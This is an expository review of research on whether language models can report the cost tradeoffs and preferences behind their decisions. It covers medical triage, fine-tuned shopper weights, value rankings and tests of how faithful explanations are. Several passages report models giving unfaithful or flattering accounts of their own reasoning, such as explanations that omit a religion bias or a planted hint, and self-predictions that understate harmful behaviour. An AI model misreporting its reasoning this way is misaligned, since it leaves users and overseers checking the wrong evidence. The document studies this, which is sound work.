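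In their paper on revealed preferences, Yamin and colleagues asked the four models for their costs in two ways. In the general version, the model is told that it is helping to design a decision support system for diagnosing a condition, such as structural heart disease, and is asked what the relative costs of false positives, false negatives and deferrals should be. In the case-specific version, the model is given a description of a patient and asked for costs that suit that patient. In both versions, the model must reply with only three numbers, and it makes no diagnosis.

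The researchers then computed consistency scores using the stated costs instead of the fitted ones. The table shows both sets of scores in percent, averaged over the four medical domains.

| Model | Stated, general | Stated, case-specific | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 28.0 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 57.9 | 74.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2 | 32.4 | 73.1 |
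| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 60.4 | 61.3 |

The costs that GPT-5 stated with minimal reasoning matched its decisions less often than randomly chosen actions would. Describing the patient helped two of the models slightly but made DeepSeek-R1's answers less accurate.

The models usually gave missed cases more weight in their stated costs than in their choices. Suppose a model states that a missed case is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, but its choices fit a ratio of 2 to 1. If the model can't defer, the stated ratio puts the threshold for diagnosing illness at a 9 percent probability, and the fitted ratio puts it at 33 percent. For patients between the two thresholds, the stated ratio predicts a diagnosis of illness that the model doesn't make.

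GPT-5 also overstated the cost of deferring at both reasoning settings. Deferral never has the lowest expected cost if its own cost is above c_FP × c_FN/(c_FP + c_FN), which is always less than c_FP. A model that rates a deferral as bad as a false alarm has therefore stated costs under which it should never defer. If it still defers on nearly everyone, its stated costs will match almost none of its decisions.

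This is probably what happened with GPT-5 on diabetes at minimal reasoning, where the stated costs matched 0 percent of decisions and the fitted costs matched 98.6 percent. When a model makes nearly the same choice every time, a stated cost function can easily match nearly all of its decisions or almost none, so the 0 percent exaggerates how far off the model's answer was. Without diabetes, the average match for this model's stated costs rises to 32 percent for the general question and 37 percent for the case-specific one, compared with 77 percent for the fitted costs.

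Llama is the exception, because its case-specific costs matched its decisions more often than the fitted costs did in three of the four domains, and almost as often in the fourth. The largest difference was on heart disease, where the case-specific costs matched 68.0 percent of decisions and the fitted costs matched 49.5 percent. Stated costs can match more decisions than fitted ones because the fit doesn't maximize the number of matches. The result is weak evidence that Llama knows its own tradeoffs, since 49.5 percent is a low rate to exceed. Across all the models, the case-specific costs still did worse than the fitted ones in 12 of the 16 model-domain pairs.

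### What a model endorses and what it does

Yamin and colleagues say these results show that models often can't state the costs behind their decisions. They write that they asked the models which ratios the models "are using", but both prompts ask what the costs *should be*, which is a different question.

A doctor might think that missing heart disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but knowingly diagnose it less readily than that ratio implies because her clinic is overloaded. If someone asks her what the ratio should be, she can truthfully answer "ten to one," even though her decisions follow a different ratio. The low match rates could similarly mean that the models recommend one tradeoff and apply another. They don't show whether a model could describe the tradeoff it actually applies if someone asked for it.

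A patient who takes the model's stated ratio as a description of its advice will be misled whether the model endorses better costs than it applies or can't describe its own tradeoff. In the first case, a hospital could try writing the endorsed costs into the prompt. In the second, it has to infer the tradeoff from the model's decisions.

The two kinds of prompt also describe deferral differently. The cost questions define it as "deferring to further testing" and list it as one of three types of error. The decision prompt only asks whether the model can make a decision, without mentioning a test. Further tests take time and money, whereas admitting uncertainty in a chat takes little of either. A model could therefore reasonably assign a high cost to deferral in the cost questions but treat it as nearly free in the decision prompt. This difference in wording may explain some of the mismatch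 for GPT-5.

### Why the fitted costs have an advantage

The comparison favours the fitted costs because the researchers estimated them from the same decisions that these costs are meant to explain. Ordinary overfitting probably accounts for a small part of the advantage. A larger part arises because fitted costs can absorb distortions that stated costs can't.

In the earlier example, a model reports half its true odds, so a real ratio of 10:1 looks like 20:1. If the model truthfully states 10:1, a researcher who applies that ratio to its reported probabilities expects referrals to begin at 9.1 percent, but they begin at 4.8 percent. The researcher would wrongly predict no referral for every patient between those two figures, whereas the fitted ratio of 20:1 predicts those referrals correctly.

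A fairer test would compare the model's stated costs with other costs that were not fitted to its decisions. For instance, researchers could test how well DeepSeek-R1's stated costs predict GPT-5's decisions. If they predicted them as well as GPT-5's own stated costs do, GPT-5's answer would contain general medical opinion and no particular knowledge of itself. Yamin and colleagues have the data for this comparison but don't report it.

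### Asking for a threshold or a prediction

It would be simpler to ask for the threshold directly, for example "How likely must an emergency be before you refer a patient?" The formula for p* converts the answer, a single probability, into a cost ratio. Asking for both the ratio and the threshold would also reveal some contradictions, such as a model answering with a ratio of 10:1 and a threshold of 50 percent.

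Researchers have so far mostly given models thresholds as instructions. In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues found that telling a model to use a certain threshold worked about as well as telling it the equivalent cost ratio. Smolin and Wilder also framed the instructions as bets. For example, acting when the probability is above 33 percent is equivalent to weighing a missed case twice as heavily as a false alarm, or to accepting a bet at 2:1 odds. For the most capable models, a rule fitted to two of these framings predicted decisions under the third well. It is therefore reasonable to treat a threshold and a cost ratio as interchangeable for strong models, at least when they are following instructions. Neither study asked a model which threshold it uses by default.

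Another option is to have the model predict its own decision. The prompt could describe a patient and ask how likely the model would be to refer them. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) does this with ethical dilemmas, asking the model not to solve the dilemma yet but to give the probability that it would choose each action after reasoning step by step. This wording avoids "should" and doesn't require the model to put a number on any cost.

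*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Laine and colleagues gave models scenarios where two decision rules applied equally well. The models were only marginally better than chance at predicting which rule they would use, although some were fairly good at predicting other features of their output.

In the largest test, *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) behaved in nine evaluations, and asked each model to predict its own rates. One evaluation measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user pushes back, separately for each exam subject. A model that can predict its own behavior should at least identify the subjects in which it gives in most often. The correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04 when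 the models were given only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they were given the exact test questions.

Even the correlation of 0.24 doesn't seem to reflect self-knowledge. When Blandfort and Pawar asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves had a higher correlation, 0.35. Asking about the model itself mainly made the answers more flattering. In the evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only the description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

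These questions were about what the model would do, so replacing "should" with "would" may not be enough to get accurate answers about costs. However, people don't like to admit to caving in or cheating, and models learn from what people write. A referral threshold is less embarrassing to report, so the bias toward flattering answers might be smaller. The correlation also rose from 0.04 to 0.22 when the models, without being shown the test questions, chose which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour. For triage, the equivalent question is which of two patients the model would be more likely to refer.

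Specific questions can predict behaviour better than general ones. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions for a particular task, such as how carefully they meant to turn over cards in a gambling game. They then had the models do the task in the same conversation. The correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour averaged 0.40 over three tasks, about what psychologists find in people, while broad personality questions predicted almost nothing. The correlation was highest for honesty about confidence, at 0.67, and only 0.22 for the card game, the closest of the three tasks to a choice between risks.

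But for most models, most of this agreement disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. A model that can see its earlier answer may try to stay consistent with it. A doctor who asks a model to state its threshold before giving advice might therefore get advice that fits the threshold better, without learning what the model would have recommended if it hadn't been asked. Yamin and colleagues kept their cost questions separate from the decisions, which is the harder test and the right one for learning about a model's defaults.

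### General principles and particular choices

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared stated and revealed preferences outside medicine, using broad principles in place of numerical costs. They wrote 23 general questions about subjects such as morality, risk and fairness, including whether employees should be paid according to how much they contribute. They asked each question in 11 wordings and measured the strength of the model's stated preference by the share of answers favouring a principle. They then gave the model 124 concrete scenarios, about five for each question, and counted how often it chose the option that fits the principle.

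If a model endorses pay by contribution in 9 of the 11 wordings (82 percent) but favours it in only half of the scenarios, its deviation is 0.32. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 deviated most on questions about reciprocity, at 0.617, and least on fairness, at 0.203.

Noise could be part of the reason these averages look large. A deviation can't be negative, so random variation pushes the average up. A model that flipped a coin for every question and every scenario would behave the same way in both settings, but with samples of this size its average deviation would still be about 0.2. The models were probably steadier than that, which would make the effect of noise smaller.

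Some deviations also aren't contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed, in answer to a general question, that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In a scenario with a driverless car, it chose to swerve and hit one person to save five pedestrians, but not to hit two. Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a deviation from the general answer, which covered only sacrificing one person, and attribute it to a switch of moral principle. One fixed weighting of harms explains all three answers. If causing a death is three times as bad as failing to prevent one, hitting one person is as bad as letting three die, and hitting two is as bad as letting six die, so swerving to save five is better only when it kills one.

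A few of the general questions aren't about the model's own principles. One asks whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, which is a factual question about other people. Another asks whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, but the matching scenario has the model choose "she" or "he" for a nurse, with no neutral option.

The more convincing results come from comparing scenarios. When GPT-4.1 played Peter, it preferred a very attractive woman to a better-paid one of average looks. When it played Kate, it preferred the better-paid man of average looks to the very attractive one. The two scenarios differed only in the characters' sexes, so no single weighting of looks against money explains both choices, whatever the model said when asked about that tradeoff in general.

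Gu and colleagues also report a second measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives more weight to departures from nearly unanimous answers. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.697 and Gemini 0.424, and they conclude that context changes GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more deeply. This goes beyond the data, because both measures are calculated from the same counts of answers. The highest score for any question, 3.0, was for a principle that the model never chose in the general questions and always chose in the scenarios. That score depends on an arbitrary constant of 0.001, which the researchers added to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.01, it would have been 2.0.

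Gu and colleagues had planned to include a third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it gave neutral replies to 84 percent of the general questions despite instructions to pick a side. It did choose in the scenarios. They suspect that its training taught it to avoid committing itself. But "it depends" can also be the most accurate answer to a question without details, and excluding the model doesn't settle which explanation is right.

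### When a model may answer "it depends"

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied neutral answers directly, in 24 models. For stated preferences, they asked the models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and care, two at a time and in five wordings. For revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which each of two actions supports certain values. Reporting a lie, for example, might count for truthfulness, and letting it stand to save a life might count for care. They ranked the stated values by the share of comparisons each one won, and the revealed values by Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

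The correlation between the models' answers to abstract comparisons and their choices in dilemmas was tested under three protocols. When the models had to pick a side in both parts, the correlation varied widely from model to model. When they could answer "equal" or "depends" to the comparisons but still had to choose in the dilemmas, it rose markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they could give neutral answers in both parts, it fell to around zero or below for many models.

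The rise and the fall both happened because the researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings. Suppose a model firmly puts truthfulness above five other values and has no general view on how it compares with the remaining ten. If the model must choose, those ten comparisons depend on incidental things such as wording, and truthfulness might win anywhere from 7 to 13 of its 15 comparisons. A value that firmly loses to five others and has ten undecided comparisons might win between 2 and 8, so the weaker value can come out ahead by chance. If the model can answer "depends", the undecided comparisons drop out. Truthfulness then wins all five of its remaining comparisons, and the other value loses all five. These firm priorities are the ones most likely to show up in the dilemmas.

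Some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, so dropping them removes most of the evidence about those models. If a model answers "equal" or "depends" in 98 percent of the dilemmas, only 60 decisions are left to rank 16 values. That ranking will be mostly noise, so it should correlate only weakly with any other ranking. Chance can explain even the negative correlations, because the correlation between two unrelated rankings of 16 items has a standard deviation of about 0.26. The remaining dilemmas may also be unusual, with one action so clearly wrong that the choice is weak evidence of the model's general priorities.

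A neutral answer to an abstract question about priorities also means something different from a neutral answer to a dilemma. Without details, nobody can say whether privacy should come before care, so "depends" is often correct. A dilemma supplies those details. A model that still answers "depends" may lean toward one option, and forcing it to choose shows which.

The correlation of 0.7 therefore applies only to comparisons where the model stated a priority. Depending on the model, 48 to 100 percent of replies to the abstract comparisons were neutral, so for many models the stated ranking leaves out most of the comparisons. The near-zero correlations don't show that models act against their values. Mahajan and colleagues recommend including neutral answers in the analysis instead of discarding them. Yamin and colleagues' decision prompt suggests one way to do this, since it forces a choice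 even when a model defers. Their cost questions, however, require three numbers even from a model that has no settled ratio, so some of the stated costs may be as arbitrary as the forced comparisons.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to bring the models' choices closer to their stated rankings by putting each model's ranking into its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. If the models endorsed these priorities and merely failed to apply them, a reminder should have helped. It helped a few small models a little, but many models' choices moved further from the ranking, including those of every Claude model tested. This counts against the idea that models only need reminding, though the reminder was crude because it required the model to always choose the higher-ranked value, however little of it was at stake. A model that generally ranks privacy above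 care could still sensibly reveal a patient's address to an ambulance crew, but the instruction would forbid this.

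## Whether models can explain the weights behind their choices

The weights that models report giving to medical errors often don't match their decisions. This mismatch is hard to interpret because nobody knows the weights a model actually uses, only the ones that best fit its choices. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model preferences they have chosen and checking whether it reports them correctly.

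### Preferences with a known answer

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 shoppers, each making one kind of purchase. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos, and Thor between two refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos, and each shopper had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. All attributes were put on a common scale, and the shopper picked the option with the higher weighted total. If Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and condo A scores 0.5 higher than condo B on ceiling height, 0.6 higher on floor area and the same on everything else, then A leads by 40 − 24 = 16 points and he picks it.

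Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 50 choices by each shopper, without including the weights in the training data. They then had each model make 50 new choices for each shopper and used logistic regression to estimate the weights it was using. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked.

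Finally, in fresh conversations, each model saw two options and had to report how heavily it had weighted each attribute, without giving its choice. It could not see its earlier choices, so it could not infer the weights from them.

| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
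| Untrained preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after practice at reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Control: reports from the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |

Because the weights are random, a model can't infer them from common sense. It might guess that most people like high ceilings, but not that this Macbeth dislikes large condos. In the control in the last row, the original models answered the same questions without the fine-tuning, and their reports had almost no relation to the weights the fine-tuned models used. The fine-tuned models must therefore have learned something they could report, although a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only 29 percent of the variation in the weights.

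Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half the shoppers and tested them on the other half. The correlations came close to 0.80, which they cite as the highest found in people.

They also tested 100 new shoppers whose preferences the models had never learned, so the models had to rely on their own ideas about things like which cereal Jean Valjean would like. Practice helped here too, but this result is harder to interpret. The models could use common sense both to choose and to report their weights, and the control doesn't rule that out. The practice may also have cleared up an ambiguity in the question. A model that prefers quiet apartments might report a weight of +80 for noise to mean that noise matters a lot, while the regression gives −80. Examples with negative weights would teach it the intended convention without improving its knowledge of its own choices.

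### Accurate reports and grounded reports

A model can describe its decision process accurately even when that process did not produce the description. For example, training a model on Macbeth's choices might teach it to choose small condos and, separately, to describe Macbeth as someone who likes small condos. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this *causal bypassing* in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. The description is correct, but it would stay the same if the preferences driving the choices later changed.

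In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call a self-report *faithful* if it matches what the model does and *grounded* if it arises from the process it describes. They reserve the word *introspection* for reports that are both. A doctor who repeats the guideline's figure of 10 percent when asked for her treatment threshold, and who happens to treat at 10 percent, gives a faithful report that isn't grounded.

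The researchers repeated the shopping experiment with open models from the Qwen3 family, whose internal workings they could inspect. This time they trained the models only on choices, not on reports. Faithfulness is the correlation between the weights a model reports and the weights it uses, averaged over the shoppers. In a 32-billion-parameter model, choices improved well before reports did. At an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model), the weights the model used had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but faithfulness was only about 0.25. Three times as far into training, the correlation with the intended weights had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83.

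The faithfulness of the reports also depended on model size. Models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, all learned to choose about equally well, but only the largest showed signs of recovering faithful reports. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative faithfulness, meaning that their reports tended to run opposite to their choices, and nobody has a firm explanation for this. In a second family, Gemma 4, only the larger model produced highly faithful reports, though it did so without the delay.

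How well a model reports its preferences seems to depend on where it stores them, as well as on its size. The 14-billion-parameter model gave poor reports when Atkinson and colleagues trained all 40 of its layers, and much better ones when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only the later layers didn't help. They tentatively suggest that a model can put preferences into words only if it stores them early enough for its existing language machinery to use.

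To look for grounding, Atkinson and colleagues made 32 faithful models and 32 unfaithful ones, all of which chose well. They estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, where 1 means the patterns are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The researchers also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the training's effect on the other task this restored. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than the unfaithful ones to restore the same share.

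This is good evidence that choosing and reporting share more machinery in the faithful group. But every faithful model started from the late checkpoint and every unfaithful one from the early checkpoint, so some of the difference in similarity could come from the longer training. Among shoppers from the early checkpoint alone, where this problem doesn't arise, the correlation between similarity and faithfulness was only 0.20, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero. Each shopper's faithfulness score rests on just five weights, so it is noisy, which would make any real relationship look weaker. Atkinson and colleagues say that their method separates groups of models and cannot certify a single one, so an auditor couldn't yet use it to decide whether to believe a particular triage model.

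### A perfect correlation with the wrong threshold

These results look much better than the poor self-reports of clinical costs, but the two lines of research score self-reports differently. A correlation is 1 whenever one set of numbers is an increasing linear function of the other, so it doesn't reflect differences in scale. Plunkett and colleagues also standardized all the weights before comparing them, and Atkinson and colleagues rescaled the fitted weights so that the largest was always 100. Losing the scale matters little in the shopping task, because doubling all of Macbeth's weights would not change which condo scores higher, but in studies of medical errors the researcher wants to know the size of the cost ratio.

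Here is an invented model that reports every cost ratio as five times its real value.

| Condition | Ratio in its choices | Threshold | Ratio it reports | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shingles | 2 | 33% | 10 | 9% |
| Pneumonia | 3 | 25% | 15 | 6% |
| Stroke | 5 | 17% | 25 | 4% |

The correlation between the two columns of ratios is exactly 1. The model correctly reports that it weighs a missed stroke more heavily than a missed case of pneumonia, and by how much relative to the others. But the reported ratios imply that it would refer a patient with a 12 percent chance of any one of these conditions, and it would not.

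A correlation also fails to detect errors that add the same amount to every weight. For example, a model's choices might fit costs of 2 for a false alarm, 12 for a missed case and 1 for a deferral, while the model reports 6, 16 and 5. Each reported cost is 4 too high, so the correlation is again 1. With the fitted costs, the model defers when it puts the probability of a case between 8 and 50 percent, but with the reported costs it should never defer.

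Most of the stated ratios that Yamin and colleagues collected were too high, and a correlation can miss this kind of error. Their models may therefore be able to identify which mistakes they treat as worse without being able to give a usable estimate of how much worse. But four medical domains per model provide too few ratios to test this well.

The shopping task is also easier because the prompt lists everything relevant about each condo, so the model needs no probabilities, and because fine-tuning guarantees that most of the choices follow a simple weighted rule. The medical decisions followed a single cost function less closely, which limits how accurately any reported cost function could describe them.

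Researchers could test this directly by combining the two designs. They could fine-tune a model on referrals that follow a randomly chosen cost ratio, ask it for the ratio in a fresh conversation, and score the answer by how far the threshold it implies is from the actual one.

### Changing one fact in a case

Most people who consult a chatbot read the reasons it gives and never ask for numerical weights. Researchers can check those reasons by changing one fact in a case and recording whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the fact. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sorts the results into four groups, by whether the fact influenced the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it. All four are necessary because an explanation that repeated every detail of the case would pass a test that only checked for missing influential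 facts.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) applied a graded version of this test to 30 medical exam questions. Another language model removed one piece of information at a time, such as the patient's vital signs. The researchers measured how much each removal shifted the spread of answers over repeated trials, and compared that with how often the explanations cited the information. The correlation between the two was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so these results do not establish that GPT-3.5 explained its answers better than the newer models.

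One question asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses food. Of all the information in the case, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32 on the study's scale), but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. Every explanation cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07, so a doctor who relied on the explanations to check the answer would have checked the wrong evidence.

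Simpler tests measure only whether removing a cited fact changes the final answer. The explanations look very poor by this standard. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) found that removing a cited medical concept changed the answer 23 percent of the time across six models. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) found that blacking out the evidence for one reasoning step changed about 10 percent of answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

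These figures understate how much the cited facts matter, because a fact can count towards a decision even when removing it would not change the decision. For example, suppose a model refers patients whose risk of an emergency is above 9 percent, and removing a particular symptom halves the odds of an emergency. For a patient at 12 percent, removing the symptom lowers the risk to about 6 percent and reverses the referral. For a patient at 60 percent, it lowers the risk to 43 percent and the model still refers the patient, although the symptom was just as informative.

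This could explain a result that Bolla and colleagues call a paradox. Removing a cited concept changed 40 percent of wrong answers but only 21 percent of correct ones, which they take as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and rationalize them afterwards. But models tend to be right when several findings point to the same diagnosis, and then the answer doesn't depend on any single one. Chance also plays a part, because a model whose answers to the same question vary will often appear to respond to a removal. The models' less consistent answers did score higher on this test.

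Removing steps slightly lowered accuracy for all three models that Afolabi and colleagues tested, although they too conclude that it improved answers more often than it harmed them. They reached that conclusion by comparing the share of wrong answers that removal corrected with the share of right answers that it made wrong. Because nearly all the answers were right to begin with, removal made more answers wrong than it corrected.

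Their other experiment is more convincing because the added hint clearly changed the models' answers. They told the models that a particular wrong option was correct, and the models chose it 74 to 85 percent of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did.

### What visible reasoning adds

A model's written explanation can influence its decision only if the model writes it first, because the model generates its answer from all the text so far. Smolin and Wilder found that reported probabilities usually predict decisions better when both follow the same written reasoning, which suggests that this reasoning does affect the result. When Atkinson and colleagues let their partly trained model reason first, its reports stayed fairly faithful throughout training, but they tried this in only one training run.

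But written reasoning can leave out a factor that shifts the decision. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave seven models pairs of job, loan or university applications that differed in one respect. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application said the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, the reasoning described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in the rejected version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approved one, with no sign that the standard had changed.

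The 12.4 percent figure probably understates how candid the reasoning was. The model answered each version of an application only once, so some decisions flipped by chance. The reported significance level implies about 350 flips among 2,500 pairs, roughly 220 favouring the minority-religion applicant and 130 favouring the other. If chance caused those 130 and as many in the opposite direction, religion caused only about 90. A perfectly candid model would then have cited religion in about a quarter of the flipped pairs, still below the 30 percent cutoff that Arcuschin and colleagues use to call a bias unmentioned. The effect of religion on approvals is still well established.

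### Using an explanation to predict the next decision

An explanation can leave things out and still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanations help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. The observer, another language model, saw the first model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to a second case that differed in one or two features. It made predictions with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes. For instance, if the explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the score is 30 percent.

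Explanations from all 18 models helped observers make predictions, with scores of 11 to 37 percent, and written reasoning led to the same conclusion. But 5 to 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. In all five model families, a model's own explanation was better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they interpret as a sign of privileged self-knowledge. But another model's explanation still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore comes from general knowledge about how a capable model would treat such a case.

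The average score was 43 percent for predicting diabetes but 6 percent for moral dilemmas about whom a driverless car should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was avoiding active intervention. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Predicting diabetes mostly requires reading evidence, while the dilemmas require the model to weigh known outcomes. The tasks differ in other ways, but the gap in scores suggests that explanations may convey a model's beliefs better than its tradeoffs.

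A user could instead ask the model whether a change to the case would alter its decision. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) found that current models have some skill at this, but even leading ones make simple mistakes. In one example, adding a misleading sentence to a maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer in 9 of 10 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all 10, yet both models predicted that their answers would stay the same. Training improved these predictions in three families of open models, though Zeng and colleagues doubt that the improvement consistently came from access to the models' own decision processes.

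Asking a model what would have to change for it to decide differently usually gives only a loose bound on its decision threshold. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that models usually name a change that would reverse the decision but is far larger than necessary. For example, a model might say that it would have rated a patient's heart risk as low if his blood pressure had been 110, when 135 would have been enough. Similarly, a triage model could truthfully say that it would refer a patient whose risk was 60 percent. That answer would show only that its threshold is no higher than 60 percent, which is consistent with any cost ratio above about 0.67.

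## Instructing and training a model to use given costs

A hospital that dislikes a model's default tradeoff can specify a different one in the prompt. To test whether this works, researchers supply the costs, record the model's decisions and fit a cost function to them as before. If the model followed the instruction, the fitted cost ratios will match the supplied ones. Capable models now use supplied costs fairly well in simple decisions. Small models often ignore them, although researchers have had some success in training small models to use them.

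### Costs supplied and then recovered

In their May study of revealed preferences, Yamin and colleagues added three numbers to the diagnosis prompt: the loss for missing the condition, the loss for diagnosing it wrongly and the loss for deferring. They then refitted the cost ratios for the four models in the four medical domains and measured how far each ratio had moved towards its target:

progress = log(recovered ratio / baseline ratio) / log(target ratio / baseline ratio).

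Suppose a model's baseline ratio of missed cases to false alarms is 2 and the prompt asks for 8, which is two doublings away. If the recovered ratio is 4, the model has moved one doubling, or halfway to the target. If it is 1, the model has moved one doubling in the wrong direction. Yamin and colleagues count anything from 80 to 120 percent of the distance as on target, which here means a recovered ratio between 6.1 and 10.6.

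Most ratios moved in the right direction. Those of GPT-5 with high reasoning were the most likely to reach the target, those of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were the most likely to fall short of it, and Llama's were the most likely to overshoot it. DeepSeek-R1's ratios were the most likely to move in the wrong direction. GPT-5's did so in 12.5 percent of settings with high reasoning and 25 percent with minimal reasoning.

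Some of these wrong moves may be trivial, because the measure magnifies small changes when the baseline is already close to the target. If a model starts at a ratio of 4, the prompt specifies 5 and the recovered ratio is 3.5, the model has moved in the wrong direction by 60 percent of the distance between baseline and target. But its threshold for diagnosing illness has risen only from 20 to 22 percent, which ordinary scatter in the fit could produce.

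Wrong moves were more common for the ratio of missed cases to false alarms than for the cost of deferral. The prompt's wording may be part of the reason, because the forced choice is still about whether the patient is *likely* to have the condition. If a model takes that word literally, the supplied costs will affect only how often it defers.

### Predicting what a prompt will achieve

Better decisions matter more to a hospital than the fitted ratio. Yamin and colleagues therefore calculated how much a perfectly consistent decision-maker would gain from changing only its costs or only its beliefs, and compared these gains with the gain from prompting. They measured each gain as the percentage reduction in total loss, using the supplied costs and the true diagnoses.

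Suppose a model must decide whether to diagnose each of 100 patients, with no option to defer. It gives 60 patients a 20 percent chance of illness, and 12 of them are ill. It gives the other 40 a 60 percent chance, and 24 of them are ill. Its baseline ratio is 2:1, so its threshold is 33 percent and it diagnoses only the group of 40, missing 12 cases and raising 16 false alarms. If the supplied costs are 10 for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm, the total loss is 136. A decision-maker with the same probabilities and the supplied 10:1 ratio would diagnose everyone, for a loss of 64 and a predicted gain of 53 percent.

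Now suppose the prompt shifts the model's cost ratio only to 3:1. Its threshold falls to 25 percent, but no decision changes, so the actual gain is zero. A prediction that used the 3:1 ratio would have been right. Yamin and colleagues made both kinds of prediction, for prompts that gave costs and for prompts that gave the true probability of illness instead.

| What the prompt supplied | What the prediction changed | Correlation with actual gain |
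|---|---|---|
| Costs | Costs, to the supplied ones | 0.56 |
| Costs | Costs, to the ones fitted after prompting | 0.91 |
| True probability | Beliefs, to the true probabilities | −0.26 |
| True probability | Beliefs, to the true probabilities, and costs, to the ones fitted after prompting | 0.75 |

The correlation of 0.56 means that cost prompts tended to help most where the model's own costs caused the most harm, but it accounts for only about 31 percent of the variation in the gains. Using the costs fitted after prompting raises the correlation to 0.91, which accounts for 83 percent. The shortfall therefore came mostly from models adopting the wrong costs, and much less from decisions that no cost function could explain. However, the researchers fitted the after-prompting costs to the same decisions whose benefit they were predicting, so only the weaker prediction is available before a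 cost prompt is tried.

Giving a model the true probability seemed to change the costs it acted on as well as its beliefs. Models given a probability deferred less, as if the cost of deferral had risen. The largest gains did not come where the model's beliefs had done the most harm, as they would have if only beliefs had changed, and predictions of the gain worked only when they also allowed the costs to change. For example, a model may defer on nearly every patient because deferral costs it almost nothing. Better probabilities alone would not change those decisions, so a prediction that holds the costs fixed puts the gain close to zero. In practice, the model starts making diagnoses, and its loss can fall or rise substantially.

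The fitted costs also shifted when Yamin and colleagues gave each model its own earlier estimate, which contains no new information about the patient. Part of this shift may be due to the changed sample answer. A hospital that adds a risk score to the prompt to improve the model's accuracy could therefore unknowingly change how the model trades off errors.

The correlation of −0.26 is probably best read as no relationship. The reported significance levels imply about 96 data points, which would be one for each of the six supplied cost functions in each of the 16 pairs of model and domain. But the prompts with probabilities don't mention costs, so all six points for a pair come from the same set of decisions, scored six ways. With only 16 independent sets, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance.

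### Consistency after prompting

Supplying probabilities also made the decisions much more consistent. The table shows the percentage of decisions that match the fitted costs, averaged over the four domains.

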